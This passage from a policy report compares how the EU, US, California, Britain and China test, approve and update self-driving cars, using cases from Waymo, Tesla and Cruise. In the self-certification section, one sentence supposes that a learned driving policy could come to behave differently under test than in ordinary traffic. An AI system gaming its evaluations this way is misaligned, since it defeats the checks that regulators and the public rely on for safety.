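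The main practical limit is the EU's small-series cap, which allows companies to register no more than 1,500 vehicles of one type a year across the Union. If each vehicle drove 50,000 miles a year, a full year's registrations would cover 75 million miles annually, and the growing fleet would pass RAND's minimum of 275 million miles in total during the third year. The cap reduces the harm that a hidden fault can do early on, but it also slows the collection of evidence and makes it harder to run a large service.

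In 2022 the European Commission planned to adopt the requirements for unlimited production by July 2024. It took the first step in March 2026, for parking only. In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the Commission concludes that it can now lift the production limit for automated valet parking, and it adds technical requirements for these systems. A car that parks itself may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles that are in its path or enter it. It will therefore have to drive much more slowly wherever a pillar or a parked van might hide someone.

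In the parking tests, testers place an object on a ramp, just beyond a ramp, behind a bend or in the middle of a parking space, and the car has to stop for it and continue once the way is clear. Other tests cover moving objects and giving way to other vehicles. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing and can ask for further scenarios.

The object in these tests is the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies its size. A system that cannot detect a crawling toddler could therefore pass with a larger dummy, unless the authority insists on a smaller one.

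The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, objected to the test conditions in the draft of the 2022 rules. In its *Response to the draft implementing act on certain automated driving systems (ADS)*, the council and groups for cyclists and pedestrians argued that the maximum speeds for pedestrians and cyclists in the collision tests were unrealistically low because they were based on averages.

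The difference can determine whether a car passes a test. Suppose a pedestrian behind a van is 2 metres from the path of a car travelling at 40 km/h. Someone walking at 5 km/h takes 1.4 seconds to cover that distance, in which time the car travels 16 metres. Someone running at 10 km/h takes half as long, so the car travels 8 metres. The real car in the track example needs 13.3 metres to stop, so it would stop in time for the walker but hit the runner.

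### Should end-to-end systems have rules of their own?

On 2 October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group working on automated driving examine end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal, Japan accepts that these systems may respond more flexibly to traffic and cost less to introduce because they depend less on detailed maps. It is concerned that outsiders can see little of how the network reaches a decision, may find its behaviour hard to reproduce, and may be unable to establish the cause of a crash. Japan wants the group to identify the issues first, then discuss whether such systems need specific requirements, and only then consider amending the rules.

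The Tempe investigation shows what Japan fears losing. Investigators could reconstruct the software's mistakes from its records of how it had classified the woman and where it had predicted she would go. With a pure end-to-end network, they might have only the camera images and the steering and braking commands.

The argument for leaving the rules as they are is that rules should govern what a car does, whatever technology is inside it. The AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles in North America, supported the draft GTR's focus on performance over prescriptive requirements. A rule written for today's networks may soon be out of date, and it may favour companies whose designs already fit it. It could also miss its target, since most modular systems use neural networks for perception, where Uber's failure began. Regulators have always licensed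 human drivers by watching them drive, without examining how their brains work.

But a driving test works for people partly because examiners can generalise from it. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) raises the strongest objection to doing the same for machines. It reports that most test methods assume that a system that passes a critical test will also pass less critical ones, and that a system that completes a manoeuvre from one starting point would complete it from any point along the way. Neither assumption generally holds for automated driving systems. For example, a car that stops for a pedestrian at 50 km/h may fail to stop at 40 because of some quirk in its training.

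Inconsistent behavior is a problem for evidence based on outcomes, because the tests then support conclusions only about conditions very close to those the company tried. Modular systems can behave inconsistently too, so banning or restricting end-to-end networks would not solve the problem. Much denser testing in simulation would help, provided the simulator is credible. A separate safety layer, like Waymo's, would also help if its rules are simple enough for engineers to check.

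The Netherlands has proposed a middle course in its paper of 22 October, which would add a management system for AI to the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. Authorities would inspect how a company handles training data, develops and checks models, controls changes and monitors results, and would not need special tests for each AI product. The proposal fits the structure of Regulation 185 well and treats all designs alike, but good procedures do not make a network's decisions easier to explain after a crash.

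Regulators could address part of Japan's concern without prescribing a design by requiring every manufacturer to reproduce a recorded incident in its own software, identify the conditions that trigger the failure, and show that a correction removes it. A company with an end-to-end network could do this by replaying the stored sensor data and changing one thing at a time, such as the pedestrian's clothing or the position of the van. This requirement would be more useful than a rule that the network must list the objects it has detected, because the list might be accurate even if the network bases its steering on something else.

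## How do national rules for testing and release differ?

In the United States, a company can put a self-driving car into service without any federal official judging how well it drives. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal equipment standards, and the regulator can act afterwards if the car proves defective. California also requires state permits for each step from testing to release. In the EU, Great Britain and China, an authority has to approve the car before it goes into service. Many of the American plans are still proposals, and the British government does not expect its full system to operate until the second half of 2027.

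### Certification by the manufacturer

NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against these standards, and nobody else has to check the results before the first sale. NHTSA can later buy and test a car or open an investigation, and it can order a recall if it finds a breach or a safety defect.

US law requires each federal vehicle safety standard to meet a need for safety, be practicable and be stated in objective terms. Since a federal court ruling in 1972, "objective" has meant that a test gives the same result when repeated under identical conditions, and that the result comes from instrument readings rather than a person's opinion. This definition works well for braking distance but is much harder to apply to a safety case, the structured argument that the new UN rules require, because an assessor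 has to judge whether the argument is convincing.

None of the current standards tests how an automated driving system (ADS) behaves in traffic. A robotaxi built on an ordinary car, with a steering wheel and pedals, can therefore comply with all of them no matter how badly its software drives. The states regulate driving on their own roads, and some require permits for driverless cars while others require very little.

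### What is in force and what is only planned

| Federal measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Self-certification against equipment standards | In force |
| Crash reporting for automated vehicles | In force as an order; a permanent rule is planned |
| Exemptions from equipment standards | In force, with interim guidance for applicants |
| Changes to standards for cars without manual controls | Proposed; NHTSA expects final rules soon |
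| A standard for how an ADS drives | In preparation, with no proposed text |
| New safety guidance for developers | In preparation, and open for comment |
| AV STEP, a voluntary federal review programme | Proposed in January 2025, since withdrawn |

Before the crash-reporting order of 2021, NHTSA often learned of crashes from the press or the police. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), a revised version of the order took effect in June 2025. Companies no longer have to report some types of crash that seldom led to follow-up, or file a monthly report when they have had no crashes. In the rest of 2025, they reported 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving driver-assistance systems. The order still does not require companies to report mileage, so readers cannot tell from these totals which kind of system is safer.

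On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a public docket for its first new guidance to developers since 2017. According to NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, the agency will release draft chapters one at a time, take comments for at least a year, and then combine the chapters. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* lists topics including safety management systems, remote assistance, emergency responders and what a car does after a crash. At a workshop in November 2025, NHTSA had discussed the components of a safety case and near-term ways to assess an automated driving system. Such guidance is advisory, so a company that ignored it would not break a federal rule.

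NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), known as AV STEP, proposed a federal review that companies could choose to join. The proposal was withdrawn, leaving the United States with no federal programme in which officials routinely examine a company's evidence about its driving software before release.

Congress could change the U.S. rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) lists options such as directing NHTSA to change how it evaluates automated vehicles and changing what data companies must report. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from January with no legal force, has sections on testing and on safety requirements for vehicles with an automated driving system.

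### Turning good driving into a federal test

In March 2026, NHTSA announced that it would begin work on a standard for driving performance. The federal agenda lists the project as RIN 2127-AM99, with a first request for public comment scheduled for October. At that stage an agency asks questions but does not yet propose a rule.

NHTSA plans to identify "behavioral competencies", which are things an automated driving system should be able to do on the road, and to design objective and repeatable tests for them. Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* links the effort to incidents in construction zones, near school buses and around emergency crews. In *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the law firm Sidley says that even a proposed rule is far off and doubts that the current administration will finish one.

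NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million project called ASCEND with a consortium run by SAE, the engineering society that defined the standard levels of vehicle automation. According to *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, its tests will surround the car with many adjustable vehicles and pedestrians to recreate complicated traffic. NHTSA has already run pilot tests of junction scenarios at its own site with several companies it has not named.

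A test that never changes is easy to repeat, but a car can easily be trained to pass it. One solution would be to publish a range of conditions, such as the speeds at which another car may approach the junction, and let the tester draw from it at random. The tester could record each draw and repeat it exactly, which should help to meet the legal demand for objectivity. In 20 random runs, a car that fails in 5% of the permitted conditions has a 64% chance of failing at least once. If it fails in 1% of them, the chance is only 18%.

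Manufacturers could cover the whole range in simulation before the official test. No federal rule specifies how accurate such a simulator must be. A March 2026 report to Congress mentions NHTSA research on validating simulation models of automated driving systems, so any requirement would probably come later.

### Zoox's exemption, a regulatory sandbox

Several equipment standards, such as those for the gear display, windscreen wipers and brake pedal, were written for cars with a human driver. A company whose car has no manual controls can ask NHTSA for an exemption, which works much like a regulatory sandbox, although the agency does not call it one.

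NHTSA grants two kinds of exemption. The first is for research, demonstrations and similar uses. From 2016 to 2025, the agency granted it to more than 460 imported automated vehicles in over 360 projects, and since April 2025 it has also considered vehicles built in the United States. The second allows a company to sell its vehicles or use them in a commercial service. NHTSA granted a commercial exemption to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in July 2026.

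To get an exemption from a safety standard, a manufacturer has to apply to NHTSA and show that it meets one of four grounds in the law. One is that complying with the standard would prevent it from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply. NHTSA publishes the application, takes public comments, and must also find that the exemption is in the public interest.

The regulator's exemption waives particular equipment standards for Zoox. The company is still subject to crash reporting, recalls, and state rules about where driverless cars may operate. It may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

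NHTSA attaches conditions to the exemption through an *operational authorisation*, which it can change later without repeating the whole process. A service may start with a few slow vehicles in one district. If it goes well, the company can ask for more streets or higher speeds, and NHTSA can tighten the conditions if a problem appears. Until recently, the agency set conditions once for the whole life of the vehicles, which worked very badly for software that changes every few months.

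Permission to add vehicles under an NHTSA exemption expires after two years unless the agency renews it, and the agency can end an exemption early if it no longer serves the public interest. Vehicles already in service can stay on the road after the two years, so up to 5,000 robotaxis could still be carrying passengers then. NHTSA's oversight is meant to continue for as long as they operate.

### Tesla's different reading of the same standards

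Tesla certified that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, meets every applicable standard, and did not apply for an exemption. The car began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that the agency will examine how far Tesla's certification relied on its judgment that some standards do not apply to the car.

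The dispute matters because such standards can be read in two ways. A rule about how a brake pedal must work could mean that every car needs one, or only that any pedal a car has must work properly. On the second reading, a manufacturer could avoid the rule by removing the pedal. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, points out that self-certification is the normal procedure, and that it is unresolved whether it covers a car without the controls the standards specify. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA quoted by Techdirt, thinks the inquiry shows the agency's frustration, since the Zoox case had made clear that NHTSA expected developers to seek an exemption.

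NHTSA is rewriting the standards. Its proposals would drop the requirements for a gear display, a defroster and wipers in automated cars without manual controls, and adapt the rules for brakes and tyre labels. At a workshop reported on 3 December, its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said final rules would come soon. The existing standards apply until then. IT之家 reports that Tesla had until 30 October to answer the agency and that nothing further had emerged. It also reports that Tesla had extended the service to Dallas and planned to open in Miami on 10 December.

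The new rules may settle whether a Cybercab needs a brake pedal. Sidley notes that they adjust existing equipment standards and create no new ones for automated driving, so they include no test of whether the car stops for a child.

### California's permits

California regulates the driving that federal standards leave out. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits.

1. *Testing with a driver.* The safety driver must be a trained employee or contractor. The company must first have tested the car under controlled conditions that resemble the roads where it will drive.
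2. *Driverless testing.* The company must describe the car's operational design domain, keep a communication link with the car, train the people who monitor it remotely, and give the police a plan for dealing with it.
3. *Deployment.* The public may now use the car. The company submits its test results and certifies that the car can obey traffic law within its domain.

To carry paying passengers in California, a robotaxi company needs permission from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission. The DMV can suspend a company's permit, as it did with Cruise in October 2023.

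In April 2025, the DMV proposed a major revision of these rules. It would open the permits to lorries of more than 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), which the older rules excluded. It would also require at least 50,000 miles of testing for a car, and 500,000 for a heavy lorry, before moving from one stage to the next. A separate state law allows the police, from July 2026, to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, since there is no driver to fine.

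A minimum of 50,000 miles would keep out a company that had barely tested its car, but meeting it is weak evidence of safety. An average human driver has only about a 4% chance of a reported injury over that distance. A car with no injuries in 50,000 miles could still, at 95% confidence, injure people at up to 78 times the human rate. The permit stages are useful mainly because they let the DMV stop a company while its fleet is small.

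### Great Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 became law in May 2024 and covers England, Wales and Scotland. Under the Act, after a vehicle's construction has received ordinary type approval, the government separately decides whether to authorise the vehicle as self-driving. To qualify, it must be able to drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it.

Under the Act, ministers must publish a statement of safety principles for judging this. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, which is close to the UN's wording.

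The Act also makes an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or the software company, responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding while the system is driving, but must still insure the car and may have to take over when the system gives enough warning. If nobody on board has that role, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. A company and its senior managers can face criminal charges if the company withholds safety information from the government or gives false information.

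Most of this depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025, the government began gathering evidence for the safety principles and announced that it would bring forward pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services to spring 2026, using a permit scheme in the Act. A permit lasts at most five years and exempts the service from taxi, private-hire and bus laws that assume a human driver. For a taxi-like service, the local licensing authority must consent.

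A company can already test a self-driving vehicle on any public road in Britain without a special licence, provided the vehicle is roadworthy and insured and a safety driver is ready to take control. The government publishes a code of practice for such trials. Britain is therefore more permissive than California about testing with a safety driver, though it intends to be stricter about release.

### China

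China combines national approval with local trials. Under national rules from 2021, a company first tests its car on a closed track, then applies to a city for permission to test on chosen roads with a safety driver. Before the car can carry passengers or goods on a trial basis, it must complete at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of testing in the same area without a traffic violation or an at-fault crash. A thousand kilometres is a very short test and, like California's proposed minimum, can reveal only gross faults.

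A manufacturer needs national approval to sell a car that drives itself. In November 2023, the industry ministry and three other ministries set up a pilot programme in which a manufacturer and the company that will use the cars apply together, with the support of a city. The manufacturer has to provide test results from simulation, closed tracks and public roads, and show that it can manage safety, software updates and cybersecurity. In June 2024 the ministries chose nine groups to take part.

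China approved its first two models in December 2025. A Changan car may drive itself in traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and an Arcfox car may drive itself on certain Beijing expressways at up to 80 km/h. Both need a driver who can take over when prompted. Robotaxis in several Chinese cities already run with nobody in the driving seat, under separate local permits.

China has issued a recommended national standard for automated driving systems and a mandatory one for their data recorders. It is also preparing mandatory safety requirements that build on the UN draft. Because China runs small pilots before it sets general rules, the ministries can use what they learn from a few roads in Chongqing to decide what every manufacturer must do.

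### The EU AI Act and cars

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires each member state to have a regulatory sandbox for AI, where companies can develop and test systems under an authority's guidance. It also allows some trials in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. As adopted, both provisions have little effect on self-driving cars.

The Act lists EU laws on vehicles, aircraft, ships and railways separately, in Section B of Annex I. An AI system that is a safety component of a car can count as high-risk, but most of the Act's obligations do not apply to it directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new type-approval rules. The sandbox provisions apply to cars only to the extent that vehicle law already includes those requirements.

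The rules on real-world testing outside sandboxes cover a different list, which includes AI for hiring, credit and managing road traffic. A city could use them to test software that controls its traffic lights, but they don't cover self-driving cars. Member states grant permission for road trials of those cars under their own laws.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the Act that would widen real-world testing, and named the car industry as one of the main sectors to benefit. A developer would still need type approval to put a car on the market.

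### The case for and against self-certification

Self-certification is quick, and the manufacturer knows its own car better than any official does. An authority that approves cars in advance needs engineers who can evaluate large neural networks, and few governments have many of them. Approval can also create false confidence. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions approval in the US and Europe with software that detected the test and cut emissions only during it. Measurements on real roads revealed the higher emissions. A learned driving policy could also learn to drive differently in tests than in ordinary traffic, without anyone intending it.

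American manufacturers also face recalls, fines and lawsuits if they certify a dangerous car, which may lead them to take fewer risks. Waymo built its strong safety record under this system, though largely in California under that state's permits.

However, a manufacturer can certify only what a standard covers, and no federal standard covers driving, so regulators rely on finding faults after release. If a company ran 1,000 robotaxis for 50,000 miles a year each, and they were ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would kill five or six people in the first year. Only those deaths would give NHTSA good grounds to act.

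Less deadly problems also reach public roads before they are caught. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews, including blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares or flashing lights. A test before release could have included flares and flashing lights, but it would have been less likely to catch the hidden tenfold death rate, since no authority can drive enough miles to measure it.

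The choice between advance approval and self-certification therefore matters most for faults that a competent assessor could find in a few weeks by reading the safety case and trying situations the company had neglected. Advance approval seems clearly better for those faults. Self-certification works well where an instrument can measure compliance, as with stopping distances, and ASCEND may extend it to some driving skills. Until then, under American self-certification, the public has to trust the company's private judgement of whether its car drives safely.

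### Evidence required before release

| Country or region | Evidence required | Who judges it | Does simulation count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Certification against equipment standards, with no evidence about driving | The manufacturer; NHTSA can investigate later | No federal rule on simulated driving |
| California | Test results, a defined operating domain, and plans for remote monitoring and the police | The DMV, plus the Public Utilities Commission for paid rides | As support, alongside road testing |
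| European Union | Scenario tests and an audit of safety management | A national type-approval authority | Yes, if the manufacturer shows it is credible |
| Great Britain | Type approval, and evidence that the car drives safely and legally by itself | The government | Detailed rules still to come |
| China | Simulation, track and road tests, and checks on the company | The industry ministry with other ministries | Yes, alongside track and road tests |

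## Does a self-driving car go on learning after release?

The software in a released car normally stays fixed until the developer replaces it. Developers collect recordings from cars in service, retrain the software on their own computers, test the new version and send it out as an update. Updates can create faults as well as remove them. Waymo's trouble with school buses began with an update in 2025 and continued after the next one.

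### Learning in the car and learning from the fleet

Waymo, Tesla and comma.ai use *fleet learning*, in which a company pools the experience of many cars and trains one network for all of them. This differs from *online learning*, in which a car would adjust its own network's weights as it drove. The companies' cars may still tune a few simple quantities on the road. Comma.ai's openpilot, for example, keeps re-estimating how sharply the car turns for a given steering command, which depends on its tyres and load. Engineers limit how far such numbers can move, and the driving network stays the same.

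One reason to freeze the network is that a fleet running the same software provides more evidence about how it performs. Waymo owned about 3,900 cars in November 2026, going by the share given for a federal inquiry in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026). At the fleet's earlier pace of 17 million miles a month, each car would average roughly 4,400 miles. If every car had its own version of the software, a month of driving would yield only 4,400 miles of evidence about each version, instead of 17 million about one. A car learning alone could also lose old skills as it gained new ones, like the Pong program that forgot which zone to avoid.

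On 19 December 2025, the trade bodies for parts suppliers (CLEPA) and car makers (OICA) submitted a clarification of the statement on artificial intelligence in the UN's draft rules for automated driving. Earlier UN draft guidance on AI is more relevant to cars that learn while driving. It advises developers to validate an AI update before deploying it, and not to change a certified function significantly without renewed certification. A car that changed its own weights in traffic would skip the validation and might also need renewed certification.

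That guidance is not binding. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its drafters changed its title from "resolution" to "guidance document" in early 2024 because the text was immature. Type approval is a stronger obstacle to learning after release, because a car that kept changing might soon stop matching the approved type.

### Testing new software silently

Before an update takes control of any car, a developer can run it in *shadow mode*. The new software receives live sensor data and chooses actions, but the car does not carry them out. The developer then looks at moments when the software's choices differed from the actual driver's. Tesla has described using this method on customers' cars.

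Shadow mode tests new software on real streets at almost no risk, but the test is open-loop, meaning the software's decisions don't control the car. If the new software would have braked for a merging lorry, nobody learns how the lorry's driver would have responded. Shadow mode works better for faults that show in a single decision, such as setting off while a school bus still has its stop sign out.

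Shadow testing also needs a good driver for comparison. In the Austin incident described below, five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus as the self-driving car. A shadow test that treated those drivers as correct would have rewarded the car for making the same mistake.

### From an incident to an update

A typical correction goes through five stages:

1. *Incident.* Engineers find the failure through monitoring, a complaint or a crash, and retrieve the car's recordings.
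2. *Reconstruction.* They rebuild the scene in a simulator and run the old software in it. If the simulated car doesn't repeat the mistake, the reconstruction has probably left out the cause. Once it does, they vary the scene, for instance by moving the bus or changing its lights.
3. *Correction.* They retrain the network with these scenes, change its reward, or rewrite a rule in the surrounding software.
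4. *Regression tests.* They rerun situations that the old version handled well, to find out whether the new one has become worse at any of them.
5. *Staged release.* They update a few cars first and the rest later.

Regression tests have to compare individual scenes, because the total number of failures can hide new ones. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 100,000 scenes and the new one fails 50. The new version may have fixed 80 failures and introduced 30. If all 30 new failures involve children, the company should not release that version.

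### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, usually in both directions on an undivided road. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces its cars' violations of this rule to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The software already had features to keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

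| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a bus and then passes it, the first case Waymo later linked to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after video from Atlanta |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee orders a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
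| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 driving systems |
| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo car passes a stopped bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Every car already had the new software, so none had to go back to a workshop for the recall. Waymo's report mentions "successful validation" of the fix but gives no details of any simulation, retraining or regression tests, so outsiders can't tell which of those steps missed the problem. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions, but the fault was still dangerous. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

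### Did the fix work?

The November fix did not end the violations. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin school district had counted 19 by 20 November and 24 by mid-January. The district stressed that five of the first 19 came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that the updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. The five counted after 20 November are stronger evidence. They came in roughly five weeks of term, or one a week, compared with about 1.4 a week in the autumn, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance.

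Based on the same figures, a staged release can reveal little about a fault of this kind. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher, puts Waymo's Austin fleet at 200 cars. If Waymo had updated 20 of them with a fix that did nothing and watched for a week, the expected number of violations would have been only 0.14, with an 87% chance of seeing none.

Deliberate tests can produce more encounters with buses. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. Two or three more violations followed. Even if the cars had made 100 approaches that day without an error, their true failure rate could still have been 3%.

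The January incident had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the empty car correctly stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Retraining the network on stopped buses might make such questions rarer, but it would not prevent assistants from answering them wrongly. The NTSB's investigation was still open when it published this account in March.

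Other cars may never have stopped. Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many videos show no visible stop or slowing, which does not fit Waymo's explanation that the cars stopped and then moved off. The district's transport director also described some cars that did not stop. If so, Waymo corrected one cause but not others.

NHTSA's query covers 2,895 cars. The agency has found that most of the incidents it identified came after 17 November 2025, but it keeps the total confidential. The incident rate could still have fallen sharply or risen, because the period after the fix was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, and about 35 weeks of school term passed between the fix and the query. Assuming NHTSA counted incidents over that whole period, the weekly rate fell by nearly three-quarters if 51% of them came after the fix, and more than doubled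 if 90% did.

According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), Waymo told reporters that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". At the winter's rate, Austin alone would have recorded about 20 violations in the school weeks since then. If Waymo's statement is complete and the bus cameras were still running, later changes probably worked much better than the first fix. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer, so the lack of citations is weak evidence about districts without bus cameras.

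### Is release an experiment on the public?

Koopman accuses Waymo of gambling with children's lives by continuing to operate near school buses. He wanted the company to take stopped buses out of its operational design domain, by keeping its cars away at school times or putting safety drivers back in the cars. The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. On 24 November, Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it would comply. Waymo declined the district's request.

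Waymo replied that its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, and claimed "material improvement" since the update (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). It also said it believed its cars now handled school buses better than people do (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

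Koopman disputes that last claim. He divides 24 violations by 200 cars to get a rate of 12%, and estimates the rate for Austin's human drivers at about 1%. This comparison exaggerates the gap because a robotaxi spends far more time on the road than a private car. If it drives four or five times as far, its rate per mile is still two to three times the human rate, though nobody has published how many stopped buses either group encountered.

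The update cycle of a released car resembles reinforcement learning, except that the car does not explore at random. The car acts, somebody notices a mistake, and the company changes the software, while people outside the car bear part of the risk. Some of this risk is unavoidable, because no test before release can find every fault. Criticism of the company is much stronger once it knows about a fault and keeps exposing people to it. Waymo could have limited that exposure, as it did in another case. After its cars drove through construction zones at speed in 2026, it recalled thousands of vehicles and also suspended its freeway service, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

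On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Pulling over is normally a safe response to a crash, but the designers had not ensured that the car would do so only when nobody was under it.

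On 24 October California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, finding that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars the next month. A law firm it had hired blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and Cruise accepted those conclusions. In 2024 it paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports and paid $500,000 to settle with federal prosecutors over a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December. An update could correct the car's response to a collision, but regulators can oversee a cycle of incidents and updates only if companies report the incidents honestly.

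With Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's customers do the work of safety drivers without the training or an employer's oversight. Unlike the customers, the people around them have not agreed to take part. In February 2023, Tesla recalled the software in about 363,000 cars because it could roll through stop signs or drive straight on from a turning lane. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis but issued a software update anyway.

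NHTSA's clearest finding is about Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. In April 2024 the agency linked foreseeable misuse by drivers to at least 13 fatal crashes, and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected the system to do and what it could do. Tesla had already released an update that strengthened warnings to inattentive drivers. Crashes continued after the update, and NHTSA opened a query into that remedy, much as it later did with Waymo's.

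According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, another investigation, into Full Self-Driving itself, followed 58 incident reports. Opening an investigation does not mean a defect has been found. Tesla says that the driver remains responsible and that cars using its software crash less often than average. But people are bad at monitoring automation, as the NTSB found after the death in Tempe.

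NHTSA's open inquiry into Tesla's Cybercab, described earlier, concerns the car's missing controls and has produced no finding on how well the car drives.

### When an update needs approval

Under American self-certification, Waymo could install its fix within 18 days of deciding to, without waiting for federal approval.

Countries that apply UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, control updates more closely. The manufacturer must have a *software update management system*, which an authority audits and certifies for up to three years. The manufacturer must record which software each vehicle runs, protect updates from tampering, and make sure that a failed installation leaves the car safe. Before each update, it must also check whether the change affects anything an authority has approved. If so, it submits the change to the authority, which may extend the existing approval or ask for new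 tests. Otherwise, it can release the update under its own procedures.

A change to the music player clearly needs no new approval and one that weakens the brakes clearly does, but a retrained driving network is harder to classify because retraining it for one situation can change how it behaves in others. Waymo's August release altered how the software predicted other road users, and the harm appeared in a separate, existing feature. A manufacturer that judged such a change by its purpose could easily have called it minor.

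The UN's experts have not settled what limits to set on updates. Their work list for the second phase of the automated driving rules includes "system updates and thresholds", according to GlobalAutoRegs. A separate draft on AI in vehicles notes that existing rules may need review to deal with testing and updating, and the group behind it plans a formal document for June 2027, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

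The Dutch proposal of 22 October 2026 would replace re-approval of each new model with an audit of the company's AI processes. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, it would build on existing industry standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI. Its main attraction is speed. If Waymo's fix had worked completely, a month's wait for approval would have exposed Austin's children to about six more violations.

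The school-bus case also shows the weakness of auditing only processes. Waymo's monitoring found the first event, a committee ordered a fix, and the company validated the fix and released it in stages. An auditor would want to see all of these steps, yet the violations continued. An audit of processes would therefore work better with a check on results. For ordinary updates, the authority could rely on the audited process. When an update is meant to correct a known danger, the authority could require the company to report how often the fault occurred before and after the update, along with the number of relevant encounters. It could also require the company to keep its cars away from those situations until the figures show that the correction worked.
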